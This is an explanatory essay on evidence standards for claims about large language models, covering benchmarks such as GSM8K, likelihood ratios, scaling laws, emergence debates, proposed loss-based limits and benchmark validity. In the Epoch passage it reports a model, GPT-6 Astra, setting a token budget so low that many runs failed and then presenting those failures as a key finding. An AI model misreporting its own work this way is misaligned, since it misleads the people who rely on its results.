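# Evidence standards for capability and safety claims about large language models

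## What is claimed about language models, and what counts as evidence?

Evidence standards for large language models are rules for deciding whether a claim about a model has enough support. These claims vary widely. Developers announce that a model has solved an open problem in physics, testers publish the share of office work it completes acceptably, philosophers and computer scientists argue about whether it is intelligent, and companies state that a new release lacks some dangerous ability. A result that settles one of these questions can be nearly useless as evidence for another, and much of the public disagreement about AI seems to come from people switching between them without saying so.

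A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, divides the development of these models into stages. In pre-training, developers run the network over a huge collection of text and adjust the numbers to reduce its errors in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training then adjusts the same network to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, for instance by having people rank answers and rewarding the network for the kind they rank highly. Post-training can also teach a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often run a model as an agent, using software that lets it choose actions and use tools. A test of an agent therefore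 tests the model together with its tools, instructions and budget.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to measure models or compare them with each other and with earlier models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likens it to an exam in which every model answers the same curated questions and the evaluator grades the responses against criteria set in advance. The evaluator usually uses the questions as a proxy for something broader, such as reasoning or harmlessness, which researchers call the phenomenon. CSET cautions that a student who aces an exam may still not understand the concept or be able to apply it elsewhere.

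### Four kinds of claim

An existence claim holds that a model did a particular thing at least once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) makes several. It reports that in tests before release, the company's new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they translated the existing proof into a form a computer can check. One success makes an existence claim true, even after a hundred failed attempts, so the claim is a poor guide to what will happen the next time someone tries.

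A general claim is about how often, or how well, a model does a kind of task under stated conditions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to measure how well leading models do the work of employees at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. They gave the models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

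Hong and colleagues warn against reading that figure as "AI can do two-thirds of the job", since the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Epoch would have rejected or sent back work of this quality from a person. But Fable 5.1 usually made one basic kind of chart acceptably on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the employee standard.

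A general claim about a model's success rate should include the conditions under which the rate was measured. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents 240 real freelance projects and counts how many results a reasonable client would accept. According to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese technology report, the testers in the mid-2026 round let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token. They also added a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the percentages will credit the model for results that may partly come from a larger budget or a better inspection loop.

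An attribution claim holds that a model has a property such as understanding, reasoning or intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that by reasonable standards there are now artificial systems that "are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four researchers work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their claim depends largely on which standards are reasonable, and two people who agree on everything a model has done can still disagree about that.

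Something similar has happened with the word "reasoning". John Pavlus's Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning, at its most basic, as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Researchers at Apple had called language models' reasoning an illusion because accuracy collapsed on some surprisingly simple problems. Then models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one shot. Pavlus does not dispute the solution but still regards its scientific interpretation as unsettled. His position is coherent because the solution establishes the existence claim that a model can solve such a problem, but whether it also establishes the attribution claim that the model did so by reasoning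 depends on what else could have produced the same solution.

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will not behave harmfully. Anthropic made one about Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, which is functionally replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel ones. Anthropic said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

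An absence claim about an ability is easier to refute than to confirm. A single clear demonstration of the dangerous ability would refute Anthropic's judgment that the model lacks it, but one failed attempt to elicit it would not confirm that judgment, because the testers may not have found the prompt or tool that brings the ability out.

### From a word problem to a sentence about reasoning

Most evidence for general and attribution claims comes from benchmarks. GSM8K is one of the best known, and it is small enough to follow from end to end. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems written by hired workers, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of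 them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which used GSM8K as one of its tests, gives this example: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; how many did she sell altogether? Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the route from such a problem to a published conclusion as a chain. It begins with a phenomenon, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The benchmark's makers turn the phenomenon into a task, here giving short answers to grade-school word problems. They score the task with a metric, here exact match, which gives the model a point only if its final answer is identical to the reference answer. Someone then makes a claim based on the resulting percentage. In 2021, for example, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the best language models "still struggle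 to robustly perform multi-step mathematical reasoning".

Every link in this chain depends on an assumption. The link from phenomenon to task assumes that the problems require reasoning and little else, but a model can also fail Natalia's problem by misreading it or adding wrongly. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the difficulty lay both in interpreting the question and in working through the steps. Because their models often got the sums wrong, they gave the models a calculator. Without it, a low score would have been weaker evidence about the models' reasoning.

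Exact match also produces errors in the other direction, because it ignores the working. A model that reaches 72 through flawed reasoning gets full marks. Cobbe and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions. They labeled the verifier's training examples as right or wrong by the final answer alone, and acknowledged that some solutions labeled right contained flawed reasoning.

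The score also depends on the procedure. A model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) solved 20.6% of the test problems when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to write out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. They also measured both how often the model's single answer was correct and how often at least one of 100 guesses was. The first measure supports a general claim about how often a user would get a right answer. The second supports a separate existence claim for each problem, and a user without an answer key could not tell which of the 100 guesses to trust.

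Scores on GSM8K later rose, and the last claim in the chain became harder to make. Türkoğlu recounts an experiment in which Wei and colleagues put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Wei and colleagues found errors in some of the written steps and left open whether the network was actually reasoning. The general claim had therefore changed a great deal, but the attribution claim had not.

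Bean and colleagues seem fair in judging the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, and in asking for more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also note that scores fall significantly on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the training data contained test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination.

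### How far a result should move belief

Contamination is a good case for making the idea of evidence exact. A result is evidence for a claim if the result is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much likelier:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

The odds that a claim is true after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks.

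Suppose a model either can solve word problems or has memorized the public ones, and a reader gives each possibility a 50% chance. A model with the skill would pass a well-known public test with probability 0.95, and one that had memorized the problems would pass with probability 0.80. (The figures in this example are invented.) The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so a pass raises the reader's belief in the skill from 50% to 54%. On a test made of new items, a skilled model would pass with probability 0.90 and a memorizer with probability 0.15. The ratio is then 6, and a pass raises the belief from 50% to 86%.

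| Test | Pass if skilled | Pass if memorized | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| New items | 0.90 | 0.15 | 86% | 11% |

The new test is far better evidence, even though the skilled model does slightly worse on it, because the memorizer is much less likely to pass. Passing the public test is nearly useless as evidence, but failing it is quite informative (last column), since even a memorizer usually passes. An old benchmark can therefore still be of some use for identifying weak models after it has stopped identifying strong ones.

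Passing more public tests adds limited evidence because the results are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, passes on ten public tests would multiply to a ratio of about 5.6, nearly as good as one pass on new items. But a model trained on one public test has probably been trained on the others, so the tenth pass adds very little to the first. Conclusions also depend on how likely a reader thought the skill was before seeing the results. A skeptic who thought there was only a 10% chance that the model had the skill would move to 40% after the pass on new items, and could reasonably still doubt it when a more sympathetic reader was already convinced.

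In real cases, the second number in the ratio is the hard one to estimate. It is easy enough for the claim that the formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct. Proof-checking software almost never accepts a faulty proof, so acceptance is overwhelming evidence of correctness. For the claim that the model understands number theory, we would need to know how often a system without understanding could produce such a proof. There is no agreed figure, so people who put it near zero will see the proof as strong evidence of understanding, while people who put it near one will see it as almost no evidence.

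Before doing any of this arithmetic, someone has to say exactly what the result was and which claim it should support. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) proposes asking what was actually measured and what claims that supports, two questions from the journal club where she learned to read papers as a graduate student. Her laboratory example is a study that finds less of some protein in treated cells and concludes that the treatment suppresses its production. The study measured only the amount of protein, so the cells might equally be breaking it down faster.

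Her example for language models is the capital of Laos. Many people cannot name it unaided, but most of them would pick Vientiane from a list that also included London, Paris and Rome, because they know where the other three are. For the claim that someone can recall the capital, a right answer to the open question has a high likelihood ratio, while a right answer to the multiple-choice version has a ratio close to 1. A model's high score on a multiple-choice benchmark is similarly ambiguous, because the model may know the material or may be good at selecting from a list.

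A sound result can still fail to support a broader claim, so Batalis's point is not a criticism of the tests. Knowing what a test leaves unmeasured helps evaluators decide which experiment to run next. In biological safety testing, for instance, evaluators may check whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Success doesn't show whether the model could help a person work out why a real experiment failed, which is probably the more important question for judging the danger.

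## Is scale a reason to believe that a model understands?

The argument from scale bases attribution claims on a trend rather than on any one test. Language models get better at predicting text in a very regular way as developers enlarge them, and they have gained abilities that nobody programmed. Proponents conclude that a large enough model will understand what it reads and writes. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. His successor, Pachocki (2026), makes a related but more modest claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text.

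The argument has four steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In the table, "loss" measures prediction error.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Loss falls as a power law as models, data and computing power grow | Measured over a wide range |
| Lower loss brings better performance, including new abilities | Measured for many tasks, false for some |
| The trend will continue until models can do whatever a person who understands can do | Extrapolated |
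| A model that can do all this understands | Inferred |

### How loss falls with scale

To calculate the loss, researchers run a model over text that they kept out of its training data. At each position they take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and they average the negative logarithms over all n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gave the correct next tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

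Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power spent on training (usually shortened to "compute"). In a power law, every tenfold increase in the input shrinks the quantity by the same factor. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined parameters and data in one formula:

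L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 and a perplexity of 6.9. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81 and the perplexity to 6.1. Under this formula, perplexity stays above 5.4 at any scale.

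The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the published data and got noticeably different values. Still, this step of the argument is about as well supported as anything in the field, and developers rely on it when they plan expensive training runs. But it is a general claim about predicting text, and the formula does not show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that one with a loss of 1.94 cannot.

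### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations did much better.

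*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule can create such jumps. People had some reason to take the jumps as a sign of understanding, since a child who goes from failing every sum to getting most of them right has usually grasped how addition works.

A model might earn a point for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with the same probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is p¹⁰.

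| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Small tests make the contrast sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 such questions, so it will look as if it had no ability at all. (Real tokens are not independent, since one wrong digit early in a calculation can spoil the later ones, but the general shape survives.)

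Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens separated each answer from the right one, the models improved smoothly with size. They also added many more test questions so they could detect small differences, and found that the smaller models scored above chance. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing harsh metrics.

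This account seems convincing for many of the published jumps, but people sometimes infer too much from it. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for an answer with nine of ten digits right. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often the right way to measure how often a model's work is usable, and in those cases the jump is real. The jump is still weak evidence that the model has suddenly grasped something, because gradual improvement would produce it too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that some abrupt improvements persist when researchers change the metric.

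### Can anyone predict what a larger model will do?

If ability follows from loss, researchers should be able to forecast test scores from it. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance scales reliably. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the others, as loss fell, performance got worse, went up and then down, jumped, followed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

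The researchers also found that the ranking of models can depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, models trained on a web collection called RedPajama reached good performance at a higher loss than models trained on another collection, C4, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on programming code instead, and no text is obviously the correct one to use.

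Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by leaving loss out of the calculation. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α differ for each benchmark. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.3 (an invented value), then 6.7 times the compute would raise the score to about 68%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula on smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

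The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed in this test and chose popular benchmarks, whereas Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider set of tasks and compared different training setups. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because scores near chance are noisy. That choice is statistically sensible, but it excludes the part of the curve before a model starts to succeed, where a forecaster would most like a warning.

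Work from 2026 suggests that average loss is a real but crude signal of a model's abilities. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which used small models of 14 to 600 million parameters, performance on every task followed a single curve in loss, regardless of model size or how the researchers had stretched their training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks plateau or get worse with scale, and argues that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. The researchers trained a network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and a model's past scores. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also recommends task-specific measures, which can stay informative after the overall loss no longer reveals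 much about the ability being measured.

There is decent evidence that more compute raises scores predictably when the training recipe stays the same, the task is well behaved and the forecast stays close to the data. But the argument from scale depends on the trend also holding for abilities that no current model has, where forecasts are weakest.

### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that training on text alone could not give a model understanding. Their argument would still apply if the trend continued and some future model could do everything that a person who understands English can do. They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the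 communicative intent that a speaker uses it to convey. Such intents are usually about something outside language, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only on form has access to just one side of this relation, so it cannot learn the relation.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O can't build one and wouldn't recognize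 a coconut, but it can reply that the catapult was a great idea. A may well be satisfied, because A supplies the meaning of O's reply.

Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. O does not know what sticks or bears are, and to give a useful answer it would have to connect the words to things and work out something new. Bender and Koller argue that O's deception would fail here. They typed a similar plea for help into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it produced fluent continuations that would not have helped.

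In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine training a system on all well-formed Java programs, without ever showing it what any program does when run, and then asking it for a program's output. They consider this an unfair test, because nothing in the training data links the code to its effects. They think text has the same gap, but that it is harder to see because human readers fill it in without noticing.

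Defenders of the argument from scale can reply that the gap is smaller than it looks, because text reflects much of the world that produced it. Sutskever's example is a detective novel whose last page names the culprit. To predict that name in a new novel, a reader must have followed the clues, the motives and the timetable. Word frequencies help very little here, so a system trained to predict such text may build something like a model of what the text is about. This is a reasonable hypothesis about what good prediction requires, but it does not establish that any actual network works this way, since a network may first lower its average loss on many easier predictions. Some researchers have looked inside models for such structure.

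Another reply questions the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. A person who has never seen an aardvark may still know that it is a burrowing mammal that eats ants and comes out at night, and most people would say that this person knows roughly what the word means. Text contains many such relations. Stevan Harnad had raised the standard objection to this view in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), arguing that someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. The person in the aardvark example has at least seen ants. The main disagreement is probably over how much contact with the world a system needs before it can learn other meanings through relations,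 and neither side has measured this.

The strongest reply is that any current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller expected a system trained on form to fail at this kind of request, so the success is evidence against their account of what such systems can do. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because O had overheard only two people, while a language model has read a lot of advice about bears. Developers also train current models on images, people's ratings and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller explicitly left open that such extra signals could supply meaning. Their argument therefore applies less directly to the models of 2026 than to GPT-2. But defenders of scale who rely on this point are no longer basing their explanation on larger amounts of text.

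The remaining question is partly one of definition. If understanding requires a link between words and things, no amount of good text output can establish it, but if understanding means being able to use and extend what one has read, good output on sufficiently new problems is strong evidence of it.

Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which is mainly about training data. They call a language model a stochastic parrot, meaning a system that stitches together word sequences according to how often they combine in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". The paper also covers the environmental impact of large models and the harm that biased text can do, but its points about the size, diversity and documentation of training data are the most relevant to evidence standards.

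"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a very large dataset need not be diverse. Developers collected GPT-2's training text by following links that users had posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Filtering can reduce diversity further. The developers of one widely used web collection dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which probably also removed pages where gay and transgender people discuss their own lives. A very large collection is also slow to reflect changing views, because there is always more old text than new.

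"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a "documentation debt" that builds up when developers gather more data than anyone can describe, and it recommends collecting only as much as a project can afford to document. This may be the essay's most durable contribution to evidence standards, because undocumented data is very hard to check for contamination. Larger datasets lower the loss, but unless someone documents them, they also make the resulting performance harder to interpret.

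The *New York Times Magazine* published a long article on GPT-3 that presented the question of understanding as a contest between enthusiasts and skeptics. Bender's 2022 reply, *On NYT Magazine on AI*, urged readers to resist being impressed. It argued that people who claim that a machine understands should supply evidence before anyone else believes them, and that skeptics do not have to prove the opposite.

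There is a good case for this rule. People automatically attribute meaning to fluent text, as A did with the octopus, so they would have the impression of understanding whether or not the claim were true. Companies also profit from the claim and can make it easily. But partisans on both sides tend to forget that "the model does not understand" is also a claim, and someone who asserts it, rather than just declining to believe the opposite, needs evidence too. The rule also works poorly for decisions about danger. If a model may be able to help someone build a weapon, waiting for proof that it can is a bad policy, even though it would be a sound way to settle a question about understanding.

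### Loss as a yardstick for limits

In November 2026, loss also became a proposed basis for deciding how far AI development should go. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

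Pachocki's data are the best public evidence so far on loss and ability in leading models. OpenAI measured the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as loss, on its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a value of about 0.99. The value was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain calculate that the value fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

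The recent part of this record fits the argument from scale well, since a steep fall in loss coincided with remarkable new results, but the earlier part fits it badly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although almost three years separate them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. It also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a safety limit based on loss, because a regulator knows that important mathematics arrived at 0.76 only because it has already happened.

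Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. His main objection to basing a limit on loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

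*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives examples from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses are also roughly equal, and attributes much of the 22-point difference in their scores to reinforcement learning.

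Kaplan has another objection to such a limit, 凤凰网科技 reports: he thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. He also expects a limit on pre-training to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

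Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because loss is an average per token and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, e⁻²⁰. If one model's developer divides the passage into 20 tokens, its loss is 1.00. If the other's divides it into 25, its loss is 0.80. The two models predict the passage equally well, yet their losses differ by nearly as much as those of GPT-3.5 and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics. Developers can correct for this by averaging over characters or bytes instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's own series may mix two ways of dividing text, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

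The proposal still has some use. A company can compare its successive models on the same text, and a sudden fall in loss, like the one in 2026, is a good reason to test the next model more thoroughly before using it. But a loss figure is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, or that it is less capable than a competitor's.

Lawmakers already use training compute, a cruder proxy than loss. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Compute is more practical than loss because a developer can estimate it before training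 and it does not depend on the choice of test text. But it is a less direct measure of ability, because better training methods get more out of the same number of operations. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity for this reason.

The European rule treats crossing the compute threshold as a presumption that developers can try to rebut, and regulators can also designate models below it. This is a reasonable use of a weak proxy, since the threshold mainly determines who must run further tests and report on them. California's count includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of what Kaplan found missing from loss.

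## Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

Developers use loss and compute as rough proxies for general ability, but a benchmark usually targets something more specific and is named after it, as with GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. A GLUE score summarizes how many questions about English sentences a model got right, which may or may not measure language understanding. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about the trait the test is meant to measure.

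### Kinds of validity

Construct validity has several components, and a benchmark can be strong on one and weak on another.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover all the important aspects of what the benchmark is meant to measure. GLUE has weak content validity. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that it leaves out pragmatics (how people use context to convey more than their words literally mean) and does not properly test negation. A model could score highly on GLUE and still misunderstand someone who says "I wouldn't say no to a coffee".

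Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Such exams use convenient numbers so that students can do the arithmetic by hand. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers, which language models handle less well. A model that can run code may avoid this problem.

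Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles the setting that people care about. Several developers have reported their models' results on the bar exam. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who replied that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions and that such exams put too much weight on exactly what language models are good at.

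Convergent validity requires that tests of the same phenomenon agree, and discriminant validity requires that they agree less with tests of other things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains both with mathematics benchmarks. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical ability, a model that is above average on one should usually be above average on the other. The two should also agree with each other more closely than either does with a geography quiz. If all three agree equally well, the scores may only reflect some general knack for benchmarks. (Some widely used safety benchmarks have this problem, since scores on them rise with general ability.)

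Different claims need different kinds of validity. Content validity provides much of the support for a general claim about school mathematics. A claim that a model can do legal work also needs ecological and predictive validity, and an attribution claim about "mathematical reasoning" needs evidence that the tests measure something distinct from overall performance.

### Benchmarks of general ability

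Much of the current criticism goes back to Raji and colleagues. They trace today's benchmarks to the 1980s, when the American defense research agency DARPA funded shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data and a referee scored them, which made it harder for researchers to impress each other with theory alone. The tasks were narrow and practical, so a benchmark only had to resemble the job someone wanted a computer to do. Raji and colleagues argue that the field later stretched this method to aims such as general language understanding, for which no comparable job exists.

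"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares GLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, to a museum that Grover visits in a children's book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, and it has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. No theory of language or vision determined what went into either benchmark. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. ImageNet's makers took nearly all their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose, and 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States.

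Others then drew broad conclusions from the results. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Averages across tasks add to the confusion because they have no clear meaning when the tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

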